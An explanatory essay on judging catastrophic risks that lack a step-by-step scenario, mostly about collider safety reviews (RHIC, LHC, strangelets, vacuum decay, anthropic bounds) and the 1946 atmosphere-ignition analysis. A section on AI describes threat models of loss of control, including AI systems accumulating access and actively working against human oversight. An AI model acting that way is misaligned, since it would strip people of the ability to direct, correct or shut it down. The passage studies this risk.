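# Assessing catastrophic risks that lack a concrete mechanistic scenario

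## The problem, the main cases and the basic terms

People sometimes fear a catastrophe that nobody can describe step by step. They may worry because a machine will create conditions that nobody has studied, or because a technology seems likely to end badly. Such risks are hard to assess because safety engineers usually start from a list of the ways a system can fail. Physicists have faced this problem several times since the 1940s, most publicly in 1999 over a particle collider on Long Island. Much the same problem now arises with artificial intelligence.

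### The collider scare of 1999

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light in a ring 3.8 kilometres round. It was built to recreate, briefly and on a tiny scale, the mixture of quarks and gluons that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. According to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, worried readers sent *Scientific American* a great many letters after it described the project in March 1999. The magazine printed some of them in its July issue, and they are reproduced in a mailing-list post, *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (Held, 1999). One reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether the collider might make a small black hole. Wagner had calculated that it could not, but added that the calculations might be wrong. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were out of the question and, while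 still reassuring readers, mentioned strangelets. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth".

John Marburger, the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory, was already assembling a committee of physicists to review the matter, according to the laboratory's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999). The committee's report, *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three feared outcomes.

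A black hole is a concentration of matter so dense that not even light escapes its gravity. People feared that a collision would make a microscopic black hole, which would sink to the centre of the Earth and absorb the planet from inside.

Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision might then push a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying all ordinary matter in its path.

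A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. Certain kinds of strangelet might convert the nuclei they touched into more strange matter until they had consumed the Earth.

Jaffe and colleagues dismissed the risks from black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets. They also remarked that people should consider the first two whenever a new machine reaches higher energies, while the strangelet risk is specific to collisions between heavy nuclei.

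### What the worried person can name

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, set out what a strangelet disaster would require. Stable strange matter must exist. Some strangelets must be negatively charged and hold together long enough to matter. RHIC's collisions must be able to produce them. A strangelet produced there must survive the further collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material, then fuse with nuclei and grow in a runaway reaction. This is a concrete scenario, meaning a step-by-step account of how a catastrophe would happen, with a cause named for each step. A mechanism is the process by which one step would lead to the next. Nobody has ever seen a strangelet, so the mechanism here is speculative, but it is specific enough that a physicist could rule out the scenario by showing that any one step cannot happen.

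Michael Cogill, another of the magazine's readers, asked what would happen if physicists "somehow alter the underlying nature of things such that it cannot be restored". Cogill's question involved no strangelet or other specific mechanism. The only ground for concern was that the collider would produce a state of matter which, as far as anyone knew, had not existed since the early universe. Percy Bridgman, a physicist who studied high pressures, had reasoned in a similar way in 1946, before the first underwater test of an atomic bomb. Bridgman did mention a mechanism, fusion spreading through the water, but argued mainly that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens far inside new territory. This kind of worry contains no chain of steps to refute, but one can deny that the conditions are new. Robert Jaffe, who chaired the Brookhaven committee, did so when he told a *Newsday*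 reporter that cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space, had created the same conditions many times before.

In much of the case for worrying about AI, proponents predict an end state without specifying the path to it. For example, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into higher-stakes work, with more access and wider permissions, until the systems have, or could get, everything they would need to cause a disaster. After that, a disaster would require only a trigger, which might be a conflict between a system's goals and what people intended, or a plain malfunction. Solving the problem of goals would therefore not remove the risk from malfunctions. Stix and colleagues conclude that society will very probably face a serious threat sooner or later, but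 they decline to say how likely any particular scenario is.

That argument differs from Cogill's letter because it has premises a critic can dispute, for instance by denying that people will hand over so much access, or by arguing that good monitoring could delay the trigger indefinitely. It differs from the strangelet case because it doesn't depend on one particular account of the disaster, so refuting such an account does little to weaken it. Critics of AI risk regard this as a defect and demand a concrete scenario before they will take the danger seriously. Some arguments about AI risk do specify a path to disaster, and Stix and colleagues collected and compared twelve concrete scenarios from the literature.

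### Catastrophic risk from AI and loss of control

Catastrophic risk from AI means the chance that AI systems cause, or help someone cause, harm ranging from a national disaster to human extinction. The harm might come through misuse, as when someone builds a biological weapon with an AI system's help. It might also come from the systems themselves, which is usually called loss of control.

The term "loss of control" has no agreed definition. Stix and colleagues compared the available definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system has to be and whether people could ever recover. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose wording *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves room for recovery. The *International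 AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts, requires "no clear path to regaining control". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is far looser, and some of its clauses, read literally, cover any system that departs from its instructions.

The loosest definition of loss of control covers everyday events, and the strictest requires human extinction, so two people can give very different probabilities for it without disagreeing about what will happen. Stix and colleagues grade events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

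In the context of catastrophic risk, loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. Both *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguish two ways this could happen. People may passively give up control by delegating more and more important decisions, because competitors do so or because they trust the systems. The systems may also actively work against human oversight.

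### The reviews

Physicists have produced a small number of formal answers to fears of this kind.

- 1942 to 1946, Berkeley and Los Alamos. Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction between nitrogen nuclei that would burn through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, interviewed by Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, recalled working out quickly that this was "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski, with Teller and Cloyd Marvin, set out a full analysis in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.
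- 1983. Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether future accelerators might trigger vacuum decay, and concluded from the record of cosmic ray collisions that they would not. Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, recounts extending the analysis to heavy nuclei at a conference that September. The conference took place at Brookhaven, sixteen years before the scare.
- 1999 and 2000, RHIC. The first version of the committee's review declared the disasters excluded "by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both", in the words that Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) quoted. The revised version, which appeared in a journal in 2000, puts the weight on established physical law. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz wrote a separate analysis of the strangelet danger.
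- 2003, CERN. The European particle physics laboratory was building the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, found no basis for any conceivable threat.
- 2008, CERN. Shortly before the LHC started, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, confirmed and extended that verdict. Its grounds had shifted, however. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the collider, notes that the 2003 panel relied on black holes evaporating, whereas the 2008 group could draw on new work about the survival of dense stars.

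### Probabilities, bounds and estimates

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). Very small ones are easier to read as powers of ten, so that 10⁻⁸ stands for one in a hundred million. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and any scenario with several steps needs it. For two steps A and B the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

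The condition "given A" matters because earlier steps can make later ones much more likely. Kent writes that physicists generally find the arguments against the first three steps of the strangelet scenario convincing, but that the last two would be plausible if the first three held. Someone who judged each of the five steps in isolation, found them all far-fetched and multiplied the five tiny probabilities would get a result that is much too small.

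Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that the probability of RHIC destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million. About six billion people were alive at the time, and Kent did the multiplication:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120

If the collider had a one in fifty million chance of killing all six billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 120, even though it would kill either everyone or no one. Expected deaths put a tiny chance of an enormous loss on the same scale as ordinary dangers, which makes one in fifty million look less reassuring.

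Even so, 120 expected deaths is only a ceiling. The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is a risk bound, meaning that the risk is no higher than this but may be far lower. Kent stresses that the RHIC bounds are consistent with a true risk of zero. A risk estimate, by contrast, is a best judgement of the probability itself. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz derived their bound by reasoning that astronomers should be seeing more stars explode if strangelets were easier to make than the bound allows. Jaffe and colleagues derived bounds from the survival of the Moon, and their most cautious assumptions gave 10⁻⁵, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. That is five hundred times the other ceiling, for the same machine over the same ten years. The gap reflects the different evidence and assumptions behind the calculations, not a difference in how dangerous RHIC was.

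Kent proposes a worst-case test for using a bound, which is to suppose that the risk is as high as the bound and ask whether one would still go ahead. If not, the bound alone is not enough to justify going ahead, although it might still contribute to a case that has other support.

Estimates have a different weakness, which is that people can produce them without any basis. Arthur Compton, who oversaw Teller's and Bethe's early work on the bomb, gave an interview to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. As Kent relates it, Compton would have called off the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. It hardly matters which is right, because Kent could find nothing in Konopinski's analysis from which anyone could derive a probability, and Bethe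 maintained that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

### Which mechanisms an argument covers

Some safety arguments cover only specific mechanisms. Jaffe and colleagues argue that any stable strangelet would almost certainly carry a positive charge, and that a positive strangelet is harmless. Their argument, if correct, removes the worry about strangelets, but it doesn't address black holes or whatever danger Cogill had in mind.

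Other arguments cover mechanisms that nobody has named. According to the cosmic ray argument, a collider is safe because similar or more violent collisions have happened many times in nature without visible disaster. If such collisions could destroy a planet by some process that no physicist has thought of, cosmic rays should have set that process off long ago. Ellis and colleagues stress this point and say that they could extend their method to other exotic phenomena that might cause concern in future.

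The cosmic ray argument is limited, though, because a cosmic ray that hits the Earth throws its products forward at great speed, while a collider can leave them almost at rest. Whether this difference matters depends on what the products are and how they behave, so the argument again depends on a particular mechanism. Jaffe and colleagues concede that anyone free to assume arbitrarily strange physics can get around any bound of this kind.

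Arguments about named mechanisms never cover the unlisted scenarios, which are all the ways a catastrophe could happen that the assessor has not thought of or written down. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, for example, showed that a nitrogen fire in the atmosphere would lose energy faster than it gained it, but they still allowed a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning might keep itself going.

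The remaining risk, from routes to disaster that nobody has listed, is harder to shrink for AI than for colliders. A test showing that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen covers only that route. Covering the unlisted routes, as the evidence from cosmic rays does for colliders, would require a long, harmless record of equally capable systems working under similar conditions. No such record exists for a system more capable than any before it.

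## Bounding a risk by what nature has already done

Cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years without causing a catastrophe, and the cosmic ray argument uses this record to limit how risky colliders could be. One counts the natural collisions that resemble the planned ones, checks that none of them destroyed anything, and calculates how dangerous a single collision could be given that so many were harmless. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the dispute has been over which natural collisions are similar enough to count.

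### From a clean record to a ceiling

Suppose that every collision has the same small probability p of starting a catastrophe, and that the outcome of one has no influence on the next. A single collision then passes off harmlessly with probability 1 − p, and N of them in a row do so with probability

(1 − p)^N

A larger p makes a clean record less likely, so the question is how large p could be before a clean record would come as a surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at one chance in twenty. For small p the expression above is very nearly e^(−pN), where e is the constant 2.718, and e^(−3) is close to 0.05. The line therefore falls where pN = 3, or

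p ≈ 3/N

If a ferry has made 300 crossings without sinking, this rule puts its chance of sinking on any one crossing at no more than 3/300, or 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true chance were higher, fewer than one such ferry in twenty would have completed all 300 crossings. The true chance could also be zero, since a ferry that cannot sink would have the same record.

An experiment with n collisions has a total risk of about n × p, so the ceiling on that risk is 3n/N. Jaffe and colleagues, whose review of RHIC contains most of the published ceilings, left out the 3 and quoted n/N. Their ceiling provides less confidence, because even if the risk were exactly 1/N per collision, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in N collisions. Tripling their figures gives 95 percent confidence, though this seldom matters when other uncertainties run to factors of a million.

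### Vacuum decay

The argument works best for vacuum decay. A decay would spread at the speed of light, so it would already have reached the Earth from anywhere in our past light cone, which is the region of space and time from which light has had time to get here. Physicists can therefore count collisions over an enormous volume and billions of years. Hut and Rees did so in 1983. Jaffe and colleagues updated the count and arrived at about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. They expected RHIC itself to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which puts the ceiling for the whole programme at

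2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

RHIC, however, collides gold, and very heavy nuclei are only about a hundred-thousandth as common as iron in cosmic rays. Both nuclei in a collision must be heavy, so this rarity counts twice and raises the ceiling to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody had measured such heavy nuclei at these energies, so Jaffe and colleagues extrapolated from lower ones. They remark that the estimate could be off by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion. That seems right, because a trillionfold error would still leave a ceiling of about 10⁻¹⁴.

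Natural proton collisions exceed those in colliders in energy as well as number. Hut and Rees found that protons have collided many times in our past light cone at more than 10⁸ TeV, while the LHC's design energy is 14 TeV.

If a collision can tip the vacuum into a lower state, it does so immediately, whether the fragments then fly off at nearly the speed of light or stay still. The risk from strangelets is harder to bound using natural collisions, because a strangelet has to survive and come to rest in matter before it can do any harm.

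### The Moon

Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon to bound the risk from strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and its soil is rich in iron. Cosmic rays arriving at a star or at a planet with an atmosphere mostly hit much lighter nuclei, which are poorly suited to forming strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues took the lowest iron content from six Apollo landing sites and calculated how often iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei in the soil. They estimated about 10²⁸ such collisions in five billion years at the energy of the AGS, an older and weaker Brookhaven accelerator, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

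Jaffe and colleagues could not use the lunar collision count unadjusted. A cosmic ray that made a strangelet on the Moon would also drive it into the ground, where it would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped. Only strangelets that started almost at rest relative to the soil would survive. More of them would be slow enough at RHIC, where two beams meet head-on at equal speed. The team had to guess how the speeds of new strangelets are distributed, so they tried four possible distributions and cut every lunar count by a factor of a million to cover the worst one.

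| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | After allowing for break-up | Ceiling for RHIC over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | none |

"Gold" here stands for all very heavy nuclei. In the bottom row, the Moon has had only as many useful collisions as RHIC would make, so the ratio is one, which places no limit on the risk. Gold-on-gold collisions, the kind RHIC produces, have no row because the Moon has too little gold.

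Jaffe and colleagues trust the top row most because they think that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron is a fair substitute for gold. If we accept iron but require RHIC's own energy, the upper bound is half a million times higher. The bounds also changed with the calculation. Kent notes that all three were ten times weaker in the first version of the review.

### Exploding stars

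Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, assumed the worst case for speed, in which collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair as a whole. At RHIC the pair as a whole is standing still, so the strangelet would be too. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the pair as a whole keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. The strangelet would move just as fast, and the soil would almost certainly smash it. Under this assumption, the Moon could have survived any number of collisions that would be deadly in a laboratory, so its survival would not show that RHIC is safe.

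So they looked for natural collisions like those in a collider and found them in open space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on with nearly equal energies. A strangelet from such a collision would drift slowly, come to rest in the thin gas between the stars and end up in whatever star later formed from that gas. It would then consume the star from within. By their estimate, this would release about a hundred times the energy that a supernova puts into light and motion, enough for astronomers to notice.

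Let p be the probability that a single collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. The calculation then runs as follows.

- Over ten billion years, head-on collisions between heavy cosmic rays at RHIC's energy or above would leave 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
- A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so on average it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
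- A typical galaxy has 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars. Spread over ten billion years, it would lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them a year.
- Such a galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Dar and colleagues reckoned that astronomers could not have missed a new kind of explosion that added half as many again, which leaves room for at most 0.0025 strangelet explosions a year.

If 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p is below 0.0025, then p < 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying that bound by 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻⁸, from which Kent derived 120 expected deaths. The 3/N rule doesn't apply here because it requires a record with no events, and stars do explode. Dar and colleagues instead got their ceiling by asking how many of those explosions strangelets could account for.

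They also considered stars that turn into strange matter too slowly to look like supernovae. Such stars would glow, and requiring that they not outshine a galaxy's ordinary stars gives the same limit. On the most pessimistic assumption, that a star takes a hundred times as long to consume as the Earth does, the limit rises a hundredfold to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Jaffe and colleagues considered this far too cautious. They argued that treating iron as a substitute for gold and counting collisions at the AGS's energy puts the upper bound from supernovae closer to 10⁻²¹.

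The worst-case method gives a much weaker bound for the LHC. Cosmic rays are rarer at higher energies, and the LHC's heavy nuclei carry about thirty times the energy of RHIC's. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 53,000, so an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would rise to roughly one in a thousand. They advised finding better limits or relying more on the theory of nuclear collisions.

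### Which natural events are equivalent

Kent (2000) played devil's advocate against both arguments in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. His basic objection is that data alone cannot give a bound, because deciding which natural events are equivalent to the planned ones requires theory.

Some of these decisions are uncontroversial, such as measuring danger by the energy concentrated in a very small volume rather than by total energy. Jaffe and colleagues point out that if total energy were the right measure, a batter hitting a fastball would be running a riskier experiment than any collider. But the strangelet ceilings depend on decisions that are much easier to question.

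One assumption in the lunar argument is that iron collisions can stand in for gold collisions. Two gold nuclei bring together nearly 400 protons and neutrons, while two iron nuclei bring together only 112. If a dangerous strangelet needs a large lump of nuclear matter to form, iron collisions might never produce one, no matter how many occur. Jaffe and colleagues had called the distribution of speeds that would defeat the lunar argument "bizarre". Kent replies that the argument fails even without such a distribution if iron and gold differ enough.

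Dar and colleagues avoided that problem by counting only very heavy nuclei, but their argument depends on how easily a moving strangelet breaks up. They assumed that it holds together about as firmly as an ordinary nucleus and so has a fair chance of surviving collisions below a tenth of the speed of light. Their ceiling on the risk varies with the inverse cube of that threshold, so if the true threshold were a hundredth of the speed of light, the ceiling would be a thousand times higher, at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Kent considers this assumption the weakest point in their case.

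The supernova argument also assumes that strangelets last long enough to end up in stars. A strangelet that lived longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could come to rest in the material around RHIC's collisions and start to grow, but in space it would decay long before a star could form around it. The survival of stars therefore can't rule out such a strangelet. The lunar argument avoids this problem, because a strangelet in lunar soil would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. A dangerous strangelet consistent with both arguments would have to be short-lived and also have some other property that kept it from destroying the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues thought this highly contrived. They estimated that strangelets that decay by shedding protons or neutrons hardly ever last even a ten-millionth of a second.

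Kent found more gaps of this sort. A strangelet in space meets almost nothing but hydrogen, and might react with it to form something harmless, although it would grow if it met heavier nuclei on Earth. The recoil from its own decays might also gradually speed it up until it broke apart. Even positively charged strangelets, which Jaffe and colleagues call harmless, could be dangerous. One would be harmless in a laboratory wall, but a spacecraft built with old detector parts might carry it into the Sun, where the pressure would overcome the electrical repulsion that keeps it from absorbing nuclei. The Moon's survival is no evidence against this, because a positive strangelet would have left the Moon intact, but the supernova argument does cover this case.

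Jaffe and colleagues replied that finding a loophole does not make a disaster any more likely. They are right, because a loophole removes the upper bound on the risk without changing the risk itself. Still, the published bounds range from 10⁻²¹ to no bound at all, depending on what one assumes about strangelets.

Kent also argues that a very small ceiling is reliable only if the chance that its assumptions are wrong is at least as small. A lunar ceiling of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ is little use to someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that iron is a poor model for gold. Theoretical arguments help less than one might hope because, as Kent later pointed out, they are not independent of the empirical ones. If physicists understood strange matter so badly that RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet, they might also be wrong about how strangelets break up, decay and react, and the ceilings rest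 on assumptions about those processes.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Hut and Rees took our existence as evidence that no vacuum decay has occurred in our past light cone. Our existence does prove this, but it may not show that decays are rare.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. However common such catastrophes were, anyone asking about them would live somewhere that had so far escaped. Because of this selection effect, they argued, four billion years of life on Earth do not even rule out that vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that we have been extraordinarily lucky. If so, our past luck would not protect us in the future.

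Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, made the point with a small model. Let P be the probability that a huge volcanic eruption occurs in some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives one. Somebody who is alive at the end should then expect to find traces of an eruption with probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to 1/11. Survivors would find signs of an eruption only one time in eleven, although the true chance was one in two, so an estimate based on the record would be 5.5 times too low. The error is larger for deadlier events and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Vacuum decay has a Q of zero, and Ćirković accuses Hut and Rees of overlooking this.

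The supernova argument largely avoids the problem, because distant stars could explode without hurting anybody here, and astronomers would have lived to count them. The Moon's survival is less certain evidence, because Dar and colleagues suggest that a planet turning to strange matter in a runaway would explode like a supernova, and if the Moon did the same, there might be nobody left to report it. As safer evidence, Tegmark and Bostrom note that neither the other planets of the solar system nor the planets astronomers have seen passing in front of other stars have turned into black holes or strange matter, and that many stars are more than ten billion years old.

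None of this evidence helps bound the risk of vacuum decay. It would arrive at the speed of light, so it would destroy any observers as soon as they could see it.

### The Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom found a way round this that does not use survival as evidence. Suppose that catastrophes strike at random, on average once every τ years. A region of space then stays intact for a time t with probability

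e^(−t/τ)

If τ is short, a region's odds of surviving fall steeply with time, so most observers will live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be unusually late in a universe where regions seldom last long.

They took an existing model of when habitable planets form, multiplied it by the survival formula, and rescaled the result to sum to one. This gives the distribution of formation times that surviving observers should see for any value of τ. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve. The probability of surviving both the wait for a planet and the wait for observers is the product of two factors, and the second cancels because it is the same for every formation time. They then ruled out values of τ for which a planet forming as late as the Earth would be too unlikely. At 95 percent confidence τ is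 longer than 2.5 billion years, at 99 percent longer than 1.6 billion, and at 99.9 percent longer than 1.1 billion. Sterilising catastrophes therefore hit a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

To extend the bound to colliders, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the RHIC review's conclusion that nature produces the feared kinds of event at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Dividing a natural rate of at most 10⁻⁹ a year by a thousand gives an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

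That ceiling looks much weaker than the 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that Jaffe and colleagues gave for vacuum decay over ten years, but the selection effect accounts for very little of the difference. Most of it comes from assuming that natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by only a factor of a thousand, which is a deliberately low minimum. The count of 10⁴⁷ natural collisions works out at roughly 10³⁷ a year, against 2 × 10¹⁰ a year at RHIC. Using that ratio instead of a thousand would give a corrected ceiling of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for ten years, ten times Jaffe and colleagues' figure.

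The method assumes a constant rate of catastrophes and relies on a model of planet formation that could shift the results by perhaps 20 percent, but neither weakness would change the conclusion much. The assumption that natural and artificial collisions are equivalent matters more, and Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the RHIC review for it. Their method corrects for the selection effect but leaves Kent's loopholes open.

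### The anthropic shadow and its critics

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the argument to asteroids, giant volcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions. They concluded that people who judge such risks by past frequency systematically underestimate the ones that leave no observers, because nobody could be around to see the histories in which those events happened.

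Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record needs no such correction. Consider a record of n periods with k eruptions, none of them fatal. In the notation above, the probability of that particular history is

(PQ)^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) = Q^k × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k)

The factor Q^k does not depend on P, so it does not affect which value of P fits best. The rest of the formula is the same as for a coin that lands heads k times in n throws, so the best-fitting value is k/n. Thomas compares the absence of fatal eruptions to the silence of a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. If we already know the number of heads, the dog's silence gives us no further information about the coin.

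The factor of 5.5 leaves out the evidence from humanity's long survival. Thomas agrees that if the true chance of an eruption were one in two per period, survivors would find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. But humanity would then have a probability of only about six in a million of surviving twenty periods, compared with 18 percent if the true chance were one in eleven. Surviving that long is therefore strong evidence for the lower chance, and it lowers the estimate by exactly as much as Ćirković's correction raises it.

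Bounding a risk this way depends largely on whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence. Thomas imagines a historian on Mars who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. This historian could clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A historian on Earth knows the same facts and also knows that they are the one on Earth, but Thomas sees no reason why this should change the estimate of how often eruptions occur.

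A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that the Martian is watching a planet chosen in advance, while we observe from whichever planet happened to last. In a large enough universe, someone will always have been lucky enough to survive. Thomas compares this to a researcher who seeks out people aged a hundred and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that their diet is healthy, because the researcher picked them for being alive, but it would be excellent evidence if the researcher had chosen the same people in their youth. Thomas holds that our position need not be like that of the researcher who picked survivors, but grants that the full argument depends on contested questions about what a person's own existence is evidence for. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defends the simple count, though it allows a high chance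 that its argument has missed something.

The algebra looks sound to anyone who accepts that starting point, and those who reject it need to explain why the Earth's historian should reason differently from the Martian. For colliders, the disagreement hardly matters in practice. Thomas redid Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation with survival counted as evidence, which means treating the whole 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as time without a catastrophe. Setting e^(−13.7/τ) equal to 0.05 gives a τ of about 13.7/3, or 4.5 billion years. This is the 3/N rule with time in place of trials. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected figure was 2.5 billion years, so the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two.

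### What the method covers and when it applies

Despite these difficulties, the cosmic ray argument covers mechanisms that nobody has named, as do survival records in general. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall examined the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. In Thomas's account of their model, an extinction rate of 7 in 100,000 a year would have given our species only about a one in a million chance of surviving this long. This is evidence against a high combined rate of extinction from all natural causes, including any that nobody has listed. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit also applies whatever the mechanism, and their examples of what it covers include a hostile race of robots spreading through space.

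Natural events can bound a risk this broadly only if they involve the same process as the planned ones at every stage that matters for the harm. The argument works easily for vacuum decay, because the harm depends only on the collision itself. For strangelets, it works only with support from theory. Black holes raise the problem of speed again, because one made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could stay. Reviewers of the LHC therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a black hole made by a cosmic ray.

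Natural trials must also far outnumber the experiment's. Before RHIC, physicists had searched for strangelets at the AGS and at CERN and found none, which at best limited production to about one per billion collisions. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions could have produced 200 strangelets without breaking that limit, so Jaffe and colleagues declined to use it as an argument for safety. The same difficulty arises at the LHC because there are fewer natural collisions to count at higher energies.

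Finally, we must be able to see surviving objects that the process would have destroyed, and someone must have been able to survive to see them destroyed. Distant stars are ideal. If the catastrophe would also have killed the observers, we need either an indirect clue, such as the Earth's age, or Thomas's argument that survival is evidence after all.

A new technology can fail all of these tests at once. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not in general apply to disasters that people make possible, and they name nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology. There is no natural track record for any of these, or for advanced AI.

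## Ruling out a disaster from known physical laws

When there is no natural record to count, physicists can argue from theory. They identify a condition that the feared mechanism requires, then show from known laws that the condition cannot be met. For example, a fire spreads only if each newly lit part produces heat faster than it loses it, so a fire cannot spread through a material that always loses heat faster, no matter how large the initial flame is.

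### Setting fire to the air

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied this test in their 1946 report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A nitrogen fire would spread if fusion in one layer of air heated the next layer enough to fuse as well. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the hot nuclei would pass some of their energy to electrons, which would give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they would escape instead of heating the next layer.

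The three physicists divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy production and called the result the "safety factor". A fire can spread only if this factor is below 1. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they hit each other hard enough, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought likely. Even so, losses exceeded production at every temperature. The safety factor fell from the thousands in cooler air to a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees.

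Although that figure is close to 1, no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. Particles from the fusion reactions travel about 57 metres through air before losing their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air of at least that radius. By the report's figures, this would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The first bomb contained about six kilograms. According to Wiescher and Langanke, bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, at which nitrogen is unlikely to fuse. In a very large fireball, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

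Several scientists wrote to Hans Bethe to ask why air could not sustain fusion when stars do. Bethe (2020), in an article first published in 1946, replied that the Sun stays hot because its radiation cannot easily escape. Stellar fusion is also very slow. Even at twenty million degrees, the reaction that Bethe thought most likely at one million would take several billion years to use up a star's hydrogen. That is at least 10¹⁷ times too slow for an explosion.

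Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident than these margins might suggest. They called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for such measurements in the early 1950s, and fusion proved less likely than the report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered.

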